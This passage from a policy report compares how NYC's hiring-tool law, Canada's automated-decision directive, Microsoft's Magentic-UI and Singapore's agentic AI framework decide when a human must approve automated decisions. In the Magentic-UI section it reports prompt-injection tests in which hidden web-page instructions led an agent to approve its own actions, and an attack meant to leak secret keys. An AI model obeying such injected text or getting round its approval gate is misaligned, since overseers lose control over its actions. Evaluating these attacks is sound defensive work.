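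The harm from a gap in the list depends on what other law applies. A tenant in the EU who is rejected by software can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, even if Annex III doesn't cover the decision. In California, the ADMT rules have no general test of significant effect that would cover an application outside the five categories. Discrimination law may help, but only if the software treated people unfairly because of a characteristic such as race or age, not if it just made a mistake.

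## New York City's hiring law: users who decide that the rule does not apply to them

New York City requires employers to commission bias tests of their automated hiring tools, but only if the tools carry enough weight in the hiring decision. Employers first judge this themselves, and usually no one else reviews their judgment. A few months after enforcement began, researchers checked 391 employers and found published test results from 18 of them.

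### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software based on machine learning or similar techniques that produces a score, classification or recommendation. It applies when an employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" about whom to hire or promote. Before screening applicants with such a tool, an employer or employment agency must:

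- have an independent auditor test the tool for bias, no more than a year before using it;
- publish a summary of the results on its website;
- notify applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

The auditor calculates the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest share to get the impact ratio. In an example in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants advance, which gives a ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants. By a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer may publish a low ratio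 and keep using the tool, although discrimination law still applies.

Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. The law therefore never requires a human to review an application, and human judgement matters only because it can put a tool outside the law's scope.

### How the city narrowed "substantially assist"

In ordinary English, a score that counts for half of a decision substantially assists it. The department, which enforces the law, gave the phrase a narrower meaning in its final rule of April 2023. The law covers a tool only if the employer does one of three things:

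- relies solely on the tool's output and considers no other factors;
- uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other;
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

The first draft, from September 2022, also covered output that an employer used to "modify" such conclusions, but the final rule left this word out. A recruiter who moves an applicant from tenth place to sixtieth after seeing a low score has modified an opinion but perhaps not overruled it.

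The second test compares the score's weight with that of each other criterion separately, which produces odd results. A score worth 34% of the total meets the test if two other criteria are worth 33% each, but a score worth 49% does not meet it if an interview is worth 51%.

Employers are not exempt just because a human makes the final hiring decision, since the City of New York applies the law to screening at any stage. But the city's FAQ limits the law to people who have applied for a specific job. If the recruitment agency's AI agent searched a database of past applicants for people to approach about a new vacancy, the law would not cover that search.

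### One ranking tool under two descriptions

Suppose the recruitment agency is in New York and uses a ranking tool to help choose 40 of 400 applicants. It gives the tool's score a weight of 40%, and the recruiter's marks for experience and for the cover letter 30% each. The law applies because the tool's score has the largest weight.

The agency then merges the recruiter's two marks into a single "recruiter's assessment" worth 60%. The score still counts for 40%, but it no longer outweighs every other criterion, so the agency can say that the law doesn't require a bias audit or notice.

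The merger doesn't change any applicant's total, so the same 40 people advance. Someone with 50 from the tool, 80 for experience and 70 for the cover letter used to get 20 + 24 + 21 = 65 points. Now the recruiter's assessment is the average of 80 and 70, which is 75. It contributes 45 points and the tool still contributes 20, so the total is again 65.

The stated weight can also understate the tool's effect on the ranking. If a recruiter who is short of time gives everyone an assessment between 70 and 75, the assessments can move two applicants at most 3 points apart in the combined score. If the tool's scores run from 20 to 95, they can move two applicants 30 points apart, so the tool determines most of the ranking despite its smaller weight.

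The rule does not specify whether "weight" means the percentage an employer states or the score's real influence. The department could argue that it means real influence, but it would need the agency's scores and marks to prove its case.

The agency has less room to argue if the recruiter never sees the 360 rejected applicants, as in the original example. The score is then the only factor in their rejection, so the first test applies, however much weight the score has in choosing among the remaining 40.

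### The "null compliance" study

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices in October and November 2023. The students searched as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers checked the students' findings and invited employers to correct mistakes. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices across 391 employers. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

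These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer with nothing on its website might not use such a tool, or may have correctly decided that the rule does not cover its tool. It may have emailed its notices, which the law allows, and the students could not see those emails because they did not apply for jobs. Other explanations are less innocent or less lawful. The employer might not know about the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or may have hidden the report deep in its website or kept the audit results to itself.

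Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". An outsider cannot tell whether an employer that posts nothing is breaking the law or is not covered by it, because that depends on facts inside the company. The researchers could therefore count the employers that complied, but not those that were required to. Their sample was also mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or shops.

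Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some were probably right. Other employers told applicants on their websites that they did not rely solely on automated tools. That alone does not exempt them, because a tool can still meet the second or third test. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law did not cover its tool.

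The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. A poor ratio is useful evidence for anyone suing the employer for discrimination. The maximum penalty under Local Law 144 is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a year, and Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination case can cost much more. An employer that withholds an audit to avoid such a case knows that the law applies, but its website looks the same as that of an employer with no tool.

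A later search had similar results. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they knew to be public by early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

### What state auditors found when they checked the city's work

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential problems.

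None of the 17 potential problems is a proven breach, and several may concern the same company. But the gap is too large for a few borderline cases to explain. Both reviews started from what companies had published, so neither could show how many employers had wrongly decided that the law did not apply to them.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department. Better routing would help only partly, because applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool that nobody has told them about.

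The department had also arranged for the city's technology office to help it assess tools. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the department acknowledged having little technical expertise but did not consistently use this help when deciding whether a tool fell under the law.

The city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to train staff, route complaints properly and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. Demonstrations could help settle disputes about how much weight a tool's output carries, because an inspector could watch a recruiter work through a list and see whether the recruiter's own marks ever change the order.

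In 2026 the department that enforces the law seems to have changed more than the law itself. In August, its web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* still presented the 2021 law and the 2023 rule and mentioned no amendment. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, pricing and subscriptions, so the department may have to divide its attention between hiring tools and other issues.

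### Three ways to stay outside the rule

An employer can get around the threshold by adding a human reviewer in name only, by describing the tool's output as advice, or by changing how much weight it says it gives the score. Splitting an action into small steps is a fourth method, and it is a greater risk with agents. Each of the first three needs a different fix, and each fix has a drawback.

An employer can add a nominal human reviewer by having a recruiter confirm the tool's ranking, then saying that it considered human judgement as well as the score. On paper, the tool no longer meets the first test. A rule-writer could set minimum conditions for the review, as California did, and demand evidence that recruiters meet them. Honest employers would then have to monitor their own staff, recording how long each recruiter had each file open. The alternative is to ignore human review when deciding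 which tools to cover, as the EU AI Act largely does for software that evaluates job applicants. This removes the incentive to add a nominal reviewer, but it also gives employers less reason to pay for a good one.

An employer might present the ranking as advice by calling it "insights" or "decision support". That label alone should not exempt the employer, because New York's definition expressly includes recommendations, but it makes it easier to claim that the score carries little weight. In the SCHUFA case, the court looked past a similar argument and examined what lenders did with the score. That approach requires evidence of how each user acts on the score. Wright and colleagues propose a simpler rule that would cover any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, however the employer says it uses the result. Employers with the same tool would then have the same duties,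 even if some of them ignore the score. A bakery whose job-posting software happens to rank applicants would need an annual audit even if the owner read every application and never looked at the ranking. The rule could exempt employers that switch the feature off.

Changing the stated weight is the hardest to prevent. The city could replace its comparison between criteria with a fixed limit, such as 20% of the total. Employers could then no longer avoid the rule by merging two criteria, but they would start reporting weights of 19%. Cunningham and Witt explain that from October 2027, Connecticut's law will instead require notices when a tool's output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, with no percentage specified. An employer cannot escape this test by rearranging its criteria, but it also cannot be as sure whether its tool meets the test, and it will still be the first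 to decide.

A rule-writer could also require employers to measure the score's influence. The agency would recalculate its shortlist without the tool's score and count how many of the 40 names change. If 30 change, the score matters, whatever its official weight. The agency would have to keep every mark, and the rule-writer would have to set another threshold, this time for the number of changed names. The method also underestimates the tool's influence if the recruiter saw the scores first and marked applicants accordingly.

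### Telling gaming from honest uncertainty

Some employers wrongly exclude themselves because they find the rule hard to apply. Many recruiters do not use numerical weights, so a manager who reads a CV, glances at a score and forms a general impression may not know whether the score counted for more than the applicant's work history.

AI agents add to the uncertainty because they often produce text instead of scores. New York's rule excludes tools that only translate or transcribe, but it covers tools that assign a skill or trait to a candidate. An agent's summary of an application could be covered or excluded, as it could under the EU AI Act.

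An employer's changes are better evidence of whether it was gaming the threshold than its stated motives. If it rewrote its weights when the law took effect and its shortlists stayed the same, it was gaming the threshold. If it told recruiters to mark applicants before seeing the ranking, it changed how it makes decisions, even if it did so only to avoid an audit. Some employers went further and stopped using the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). One company told Wright and colleagues that it had done this for its New York jobs. Dropping the tools complies with the law, but applicants may not be better off, since nobody has to audit the human reviewers for bias.

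Honest employers would benefit from more worked examples and from a way to ask the department about a tool before using it. Answering these questions would take staff time, and each published example would also show less honest employers where the law stops applying.

Requiring employers to record why a tool falls outside the law would help with both problems. The EU AI Act already requires such a record from providers that claim an exemption from its high-risk rules. Every employer with a scoring tool would have some extra paperwork, but an inspector could compare the stated reason with the employer's shortlists, and a missing record would itself be a breach. An agency that uses an agent to rank candidates could take much of the evidence from the agent's log, provided the log shows whether the recruiter entered each mark before or after seeing the score.

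## Canada's directive: human decisions required above an impact score

Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire to decide how much human involvement an automated system needs. A department completes it before launch, and the score puts the system in one of four levels. A human must make the final decision at the top two levels, while the software may decide alone at the bottom two. As in New York, the organisation that wants to use the system is the first to judge whether the stricter rule applies.

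### Which systems the directive covers

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019, is a policy that binds federal departments, not a statute. It applies to any system developed or bought after April 2020 that a department uses to make an administrative decision "or a related assessment about a client". An administrative decision, such as whether a person qualifies for a benefit, is one that an official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

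The phrase "related assessment" extends the directive to preparatory steps. If a department used a credit score like SCHUFA's to help decide on benefits, the directive would apply to the score, and nobody would first have to show that officers nearly always followed it. The directive also covers technology that only assists human judgement, so a department cannot avoid it by having an officer sign each decision. Under the GDPR or California's rules, by contrast, adequate human involvement takes a decision outside the restrictions.

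### From answers to an impact level

The questionnaire is called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, last updated in May 2026, it has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the measures a department takes to manage those risks.

The risk questions produce the raw impact score, which can reach 169 points. Questions about data account for up to 55 points and questions about the effects on people and the environment for up to 52. The rest come from questions about the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). The mitigation score can reach 77 points, with 10 for consulting people about the system and 67 for data quality, procedural fairness and privacy.

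If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, it has no effect. At 80% or more, the department deducts 15% from the raw impact score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the level.

| Level | Score | Typical effects of a decision | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, easily reversible, brief | The system |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, likely reversible, short-term | The system |
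| III | 51–75% | High, difficult to reverse, potentially ongoing | A human makes the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible, perpetual | A human makes the final decision |

The 2023 version of the directive allows decisions at Levels I and II "without direct human involvement". At Levels III and IV it also requires "specific human intervention points" earlier in the process. It does not define what the human has to do at those points. An officer who signed 300 refusals an hour might therefore formally comply.

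The government has since amended the directive, most recently in June 2025, according to government slides hosted by NAPPO, a regional plant health organisation. The draft for that amendment, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the division between Levels II and III but gave humans more to do on both sides of it. At the lower levels, they would take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system. At the higher levels, they would have to review its decisions or recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness". The adopted text differs from the draft, since the current page on the questionnaire cites some subsections under different numbers, but that page confirms that human involvement still increases with the level.

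The draft would also require departments to document every human override and use these records to find problems. Uber lost its case in Amsterdam partly because it had no examples or figures on such overrides.

### How a system at 58% loses its human decision

A system with a raw impact score of 98 out of 169 points (58%) is at Level III, so an officer must make every final decision. If the department earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points (just over 80%), it deducts 15% of the raw score, or 14.7 points. The remaining 83.3 points are 49.3% of the maximum, so the system falls to Level II and may decide alone. It would also fall to Level II if "15%" meant 15 percentage points, because its score would then be 43%.

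The same thing happens to any system with a raw score between 51% and about 58.8%, roughly the bottom third of Level III. A system at 60% would fall to exactly 51% and still need a human to decide. The mitigation cut-off is just as sharp. With 61 mitigation points instead of 62, the department would have 79% of the maximum, get no deduction and have to keep its officers making the decisions.

Some safeguards remain after the drop. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires outside experts to review systems at Levels II, III and IV. Under the 2024 draft, a person refused a benefit would still get an individual explanation at Level II. But the department would no longer need approval from its deputy head, the civil servant who runs it, and its staff would no longer need the recurring technical training required at Level III.

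### Whether safeguards should replace a human decision

There is a case for rewarding a department that has checked its data for bias, set up an audit trail and given people a quick way to appeal, because these steps make its system less dangerous. Human decisions are probably the directive's most expensive requirement, so the prospect of avoiding them gives departments a strong incentive to meet the other requirements well. The reward is also limited, since the deduction can never lower a system by more than one level.

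The weakness is that the safeguards protect people against different things. Suppose the software misreads a payslip and refuses someone a benefit. An officer who read the file could catch the mistake before the refusal went out. Better privacy protection or more consultation with interest groups would earn mitigation points but would not catch the mistake. An appeal process could correct it later, but only if the person appealed and could manage without the money until then.

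The government could keep the incentive and remove most of this problem by using the raw score to decide whether a human must make the decision and the reduced score for everything else. Departments would gain less from mitigation, but their safeguards would add to the human decision instead of replacing it.

A more basic problem is how the points add up. The questions on effects and the type of decision are worth 60 points together. A system with all 60 and no others would score 36%, which is Level II, even though its decisions had the gravest possible effects. It would need about 26 more points for other reasons, such as sensitive data or an algorithm that is hard to explain, before a human had to decide. Few real systems would have such a lopsided score, because grave decisions usually involve personal data. But the level that determines whether a human must decide is based on a project's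 overall risk, when the case for requiring one depends mainly on how the decision affects the person.

### How a department could game the score

The questionnaire is open source, so departments can see how the scoring works, and it shows the score as the user fills it in. An earlier online version, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, invites departments to use it "as many times as you need" during design and implementation.

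This openness lets a team whose system scores 102 points (60.4%) see that the system would remain at Level III even with full credit for mitigation, but would drop to Level II if it also lost three points. If the team decides to collect less sensitive data, the system becomes safer, which is what the questionnaire is for. But the team could also lower the score without changing the system, by reconsidering a judgement. Changing one answer could be enough, since the question about the type of decision alone is worth up to 8 points.

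*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined the completed impact assessment of a Canadian tool that reads and assesses employee reviews. It found that some yes/no questions, such as "Are the stakes of the decision very high?", seemed subjective and that the form left no room to explain the answer.

The Government of Canada also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, because a department gets as little credit as possible for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But on questions about risk, a department that has not checked whether its system could harm people scores lower than one that checked and found that it could. Requiring the highest-scoring option for unknown risks would give departments a reason to investigate them.

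Several checks make gaming harder. Departments must publish their final results and be prepared to show documentary evidence on request. They complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch, so a reviewer who had both versions could ask why an answer changed. Under the 2024 draft, the outside experts would also review the assessment, not just the system. However, Level I requires no peer review, so these experts would not see a system that its department had scored at that level.

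### What published assessments show

Departments were slow to publish their assessments. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, an article from the directive's early days, cites a *Globe and Mail* report that only one had appeared, from the Treasury Board itself. In the same article, the critic McKelvey argued that a questionnaire might be a weak evaluation tool and that the impact score left room for interpretation. The Treasury Board replied that institutions were responsible for publishing their own results and that more would follow. This left open who would notice if a department did not publish.

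More assessments followed. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada had published seven by December 2023, according to its reply to a parliamentary question, *CIMM* (2023). Seven assessments from one department are weak evidence of how impact levels are spread across the government.

According to the World Privacy Forum's report *AI Governance on the Ground*, the process relies on self-assessment, as do similar tools from the Government of Dubai and a university in Ghana. The Government of Canada advises departments to have a team with a mix of expertise complete the questionnaire. Two teams acting in good faith could still give the same system different scores, which matters most for systems near 51%. *Dynamic Documentation* examined only one assessment, which barely discussed why the system might produce undesirable effects and asked only about the general type of training data, so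 readers could check little of the reasoning behind the score.

In at least one published assessment, the department received no deduction. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage a claims workload lists both the raw score and the final score as 30 points, which is Level I. A deduction would not have changed the level, because Level I is the lowest.

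The number of missing assessments is hard to determine. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in the government's first AI register, released in November 2025, and found that 86% were for internal use. Many of those would not make decisions about clients, so the total does not show how many systems should have had an assessment. As with New York's employers, a missing document could mean that the rule does not apply or that someone ignored it. The paper also found that the register obscured the discretion and training needed to operate the systems, so the register is of little help in assessing human control.

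In its third review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat acknowledged some of these problems and identified "critical gaps" that limited how well the directive supported transparency, accountability and fairness. The secretariat's consultation paper, *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, proposed that departments publish assessments before launch, and the 2023 version of the directive requires this. The secretariat has also written a guide to make answers more consistent, according to its *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. The 2024 draft would make the secretariat responsible for monitoring how departments implement the policy.

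### One score for everything an agent does

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, published separately from the directive in May 2026, warns of risks that come from an agent's ability to act, such as unintended interactions with other systems. It tells departments to always consult on whether the directive applies. If the directive applies, the department must give the agent an impact level before launch.

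A single level works well enough for software that makes one kind of decision, but an agent may make several. Suppose a benefits agent handles 1,000 requests a month, of which 950 ask for more time to send in a form and 50 are claims for the benefit. At Level III, an officer would have to decide all 1,000, which would take about 83 hours at five minutes each. At Level II, an officer wouldn't have to decide any. Neither level fits, because an officer needs to decide the 50 claims, which would take about four hours, but probably doesn't need to decide the extensions.

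The department could assess the two functions as separate systems, with extensions at Level I and claims at Level III. The officer could then concentrate on claims, but the agent would have to sort the requests correctly. If it mistook a claim for a request for more time, no officer would see it. A department could also game the scoring by splitting a claim into several small assessments that each score low. Because the directive covers "related assessments", each part would still need a score, but nobody would have to add the scores together. Some approval rules for agents grade each action when the agent proposes it, instead of setting one level for the whole system.

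Agents can also start behaving differently without anyone modifying them. Departments must update an assessment when a system's functionality or scope changes, and the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new one after significant modifications. Giving an agent access to a payment system would clearly count as significant. It is less clear whether adopting a supplier's new language model would, although the new model might make the agent much more likely to refuse claims. If the agent began by itself to search only for applicants with five years' experience, as in the recruitment example, there would be no modification to report.

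AIGS Canada's submission to the government, *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), called for continuous monitoring and mandatory safety cases, which are documented, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for its use. Continuous monitoring would address these changes better than a scheduled review, provided it covered individual actions as well as overall error rates. The directive already requires departments to monitor outcomes on a schedule, but an agent could refuse hundreds of people between two checks.

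The questionnaire is more useful for deciding what an agent should be able to do at all. Its questions about how long an effect lasts and whether anyone can reverse it apply to a deletion or a payment as well as to a benefit decision. The government lets anyone reuse the tool, so the recruitment agency could answer these questions once for each of its agent's five tasks. It might then block the agent from deleting files, let it buy advertisements up to a total budget and require a recruiter to decide on rejections. The agency would still need a check while the agent was working, because nobody can answer the questions in advance for steps the agent generates along the way.

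## Magentic-UI and Singapore's framework: written tests for which agent actions need approval

Canada's questionnaire gives a whole system one level before launch. An approval gate can instead check each action when the agent proposes it, but someone must first write a test for which actions need human approval. Microsoft Research published such a test in full in July 2025, as part of its experimental agent Magentic-UI. Singapore's government has published broader guidance that leaves each organisation to write its own test.

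### How Magentic-UI decides when to ask

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that browse the web, run code and work with files for a user. The user has to accept a plan before the work starts. After that, software called the action guard checks each action before it runs.

The developer gives every type of action one of three labels in advance:

- **Always irreversible**, such as uploading a file. The user has to approve it.
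- **Never irreversible**, such as scrolling down a page. It runs without a check.
- **Maybe irreversible**, such as clicking a button. A language model judges the particular case.

The third label exists because one click can open a menu and another can pay for a flight. The judging model receives the proposed action and the history of the task. Its instructions require approval for any action that is "irreversible or is potentially harmful or impactful", and set out four questions. A yes to any of them is enough:

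- Could the action affect the user's safety or security in the real world?
- Could it make a change that nobody can reverse, or that takes complicated steps to undo?
- Does it affect privacy, the integrity of data or the state of an important system?
- Could it have a real effect on other users or on outside parties?

In the instructions' examples, submitting a form, sending an email, buying something and typing sensitive information all need approval. Ordinary web searches, harmless code and clicks that only move the cursor to another box do not. These examples are incomplete, and under the instructions the model should require approval when it is unsure.

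The test therefore combines a principle with a list of examples. Clicking "cancel appointment" on a hospital's website is not on the list, but under the principle the model should still stop for approval if the next free appointment is in three months.

The labels are also a list, and they override the principle because the model does not review actions labelled "never irreversible". If the recruitment agency's developer gave that label to database searches, the search that excludes everyone with less than five years' experience would run unchecked, even though it affects outside parties.

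Some of the examples are hard to apply. Creating files does not require approval in general, but code that creates files the user has not approved does, so the model has to infer from the history what the user has approved. The model also outputs only yes or no, so the user does not learn why approval is needed. *Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes a design that would send the reviewer the intended action, the rule that blocked it and the agent's reasoning about whether the action was allowed.

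### What the evaluation measured about approvals

Mozannar and colleagues ran Magentic-UI on four standard sets of tasks with the action guard switched off, so those scores do not reflect the effect of approvals. In another test, adding a simulated user with extra information about each task raised the share of tasks completed from 30.3% to 51.9%. The agents asked this user for help in 10% of tasks. This supports letting agents ask for information, which is different from asking for permission.

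Twelve people then used the system for an hour each, running three tasks at once, including a pizza order. Six thought that adding an item to a shopping cart did not need their approval. Four supported approvals for payments. Two were happy with the number of prompts, and two others preferred more than were strictly necessary. Four wanted a third option besides approving or rejecting.

A single setting will not suit all these people, and Mozannar and colleagues call tuning interruptions an open problem. They suggest that users may want fewer approvals as they come to trust an agent. That could be risky, because people do not always check before they trust. One participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway.

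The researchers also tried 24 attacks, such as a web page with hidden instructions to leak secret keys. None worked on the standard version. But that version also keeps the agents in an isolated environment without the user's files and passwords, so the result does not show how much the approvals contributed. In one scenario, the agent printed system settings that can contain secret keys, but the isolation kept the keys safe.

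With the protections switched off, hidden instructions led the agent to log in to its own interface and approve its own actions, so an approval gate can't be relied on if the agent has access to the "approve" button.

The evaluation did not measure how often the judging model was wrong. The researchers could measure this by having people decide which of 1,000 actions need approval and comparing the model's answers with theirs. Suppose 50 of the actions need approval, and the model flags 45 of them along with 95 harmless ones. It would miss 10% of the actions that need approval, and about two-thirds of the user's 140 prompts would be unnecessary. The evaluation also did not test whether users would reject a harmful action when asked to approve it.

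The tests used GPT-4o and o4-mini, which much stronger models have since replaced. A newer model would probably judge more accurately, but actions the developer labelled as safe would still never reach it.

### Singapore's checkpoints and risk factors

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The agency issued version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it in June.

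The framework is guidance, and stricter rules may follow. In October the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). The current guidelines apply to agents in the meantime, according to Tan's *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (2026). A week later, IMDA launched a starter kit for testing agents, which covers the tools they use, the data they access and the decisions they make (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, 2026).

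IMDA recommends the same four kinds of checkpoint as Spain's data protection authority (high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user), with the same examples.

An organisation should consider how bad a mistake would be, and how likely, before deciding whether to use an agent for a task at all. The severity depends on how much error the task can tolerate, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can change data or only read it, and whether its changes are easy to reverse. A mistake is more likely if the task is complex, or if the agent plans its own steps or reads untrusted material.

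These factors mostly describe the agent, so an organisation still has to work out which of its actions need a checkpoint. One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company did this. Dayos, a business software company, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a human could realistically review it. The results were:

- **60% of requests**, including password resets, go to the agent alone. The employee who made the request confirms the solution, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.
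- **30%**, including faulty connections between systems, go to the agent for diagnosis. An engineer has to approve the repair.
- **10%**, including security changes, stay with humans.

Dayos's third question is unusual because it lets Dayos keep an action away from the agent when nobody has the time or knowledge to check it. A company that asks only about risk may require human approval for that action instead.

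### Singapore's advice on keeping approval effective

A checkpoint is of little use if the reviewer approves everything. IMDA advises organisations to keep requests short and make the risk clear, since few people will read a long log. Reviewers should have expertise in the subject, and for complex proposals it may be better to let them edit the plan than only approve or reject it. That would give the four Magentic-UI users the third option they wanted. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require a written justification before the reviewer approves or rejects.

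The framework also recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. A low override rate may mean that reviewers are approving actions without checking them, though an organisation would need a test with planted errors, like the one suggested for the recruiter, to be sure. Response times are more informative when the length of the material is known, because a reviewer who approves a ten-page contract in eight seconds can't have read it.

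IMDA suggests refusing an action by default if no reviewer is available or no approval policy covers it. This default suits a rejection email but not an urgent step such as freezing an account during a fraud.

IMDA also prefers controls built into the software over instructions in the agent's prompt, which the agent may bypass or "forget". Magentic-UI's design partly fits this advice because its guard is separate from the agent that proposes the action. But the model that judges the action also relies on a prompt, and the task history it reads may include text from a malicious website.

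Two case studies show that the value of human approval depends on what the reviewer sees. Tencent's coding agent explains complex commands in plain language, for example by telling the user that a command will copy a database without changing it. This helps people who cannot read the command, but if the same model writes both the command and the explanation, a mistake could appear in both. X0PA, a recruitment software company, shows humans the agent's scores and reasons and has them approve the shortlist and the final selection. But approving the shortlist rejects everyone else, whether or not the recruiter has opened their files.

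### Tiers, and what happens to unlisted actions

Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, recommends a simpler arrangement to its customers. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* divides actions into three tiers:

- **Autonomous**: the agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions alone.
- **Notify**: the agent carries out medium-risk actions and makes the operator aware of them.
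- **Approve**: the agent waits for a human before any high-risk or irreversible action.

The customer writes the tiers as rules that software enforces before the agent can act. An automatic filter first removes proposals that break a policy, so reviewers see only the doubtful ones. If a reviewer does not respond in time, the request goes to someone else or the system falls back to a safe default.

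AWS wants each request to include the agent's past actions, its reasoning and an assessment of the impact. That conflicts somewhat with IMDA's advice to be brief. A reviewer needs the history to notice a cumulative violation, but few people will read the history of a task with 200 steps.

The middle tier removes many interruptions, but a notification does not stop the action, and it helps only if someone reads it while there is still time to act. If the agent buys a ticket on Friday evening and the refund period ends on Saturday, an operator who opens the notification on Monday is too late to get a refund.

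Designs also differ in how they treat an action that nobody foresaw. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a gate that first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a safe list, and sends the rest to a human. Magentic-UI sends unclear clicks to a model instead. Asking a human by default is safer at first, but it produces more prompts, and Huang and Zhou warn that too many prompts lead users to approve by reflex. The operator will then want to add more actions to the safe list, and any addition could be a mistake.

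### A rule with three conditions

A textbook published in 2026 reduces the decision to a formula. The rule in Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, can be written like this:

**Ask a human if p < τ, or a ∈ I, or c > B**

Here p is the estimated probability that action a will succeed, and τ is the lowest acceptable probability. I is a list of irreversible actions, c is the cost, and B is the most the agent may spend without approval.

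Suppose the recruitment agency sets τ at 0.9 and B at €100, and lists two irreversible actions: deleting a file and sending an email outside the agency. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Proposed action | p | On the list? | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy one advertisement | 0.95 | No | €80 | Act |
| Buy six advertisements in one order | 0.95 | No | €480 | Ask: over budget |
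| Delete an old applicant file | 0.99 | Yes | €0 | Ask: irreversible |
| Score an unusual CV | 0.85 | No | €0 | Ask: low confidence |
| Email a rejection | 0.97 | Yes | €0 | Ask: irreversible |
| Mark an applicant "rejected" in the database | 0.97 | No | €0 | Act |

Any one condition is enough to require approval, so high confidence cannot offset the risk of a deletion. In Canada's scoring system, by contrast, good safeguards can remove the need for a human decision.

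The last two rows concern the same decision about the same person. The agent needs approval to send the email but not to change the database, because the agency can reverse the change. If another program emails everyone marked "rejected" each night, no human approves any of the rejections. At 97% accuracy, about 11 of the 360 would be wrong.

"Success" is also ambiguous. An agent may estimate a 99% chance that a rejection email will arrive but only a 70% chance that the applicant deserves to be rejected. The rule protects the applicant only if p is the second estimate.

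Roitman sets the threshold according to the stakes, and suggests 0.9 for a medical agent and 0.5 for one that summarises text. *Act or Escalate?* (DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows how to calculate it. If a mistake costs w, a human review costs r, and the agent is right with probability p, then acting without a review has an expected cost of (1 − p) × w. The agent should ask for a review when this is more than r, that is, when p is below 1 − r/w.

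For example, if a review costs €1 and a mistake €4, the threshold is 75%. An agent that is 80% sure has an expected loss of €0.80 and should act. At 70% the expected loss is €1.20, so the agent should ask.

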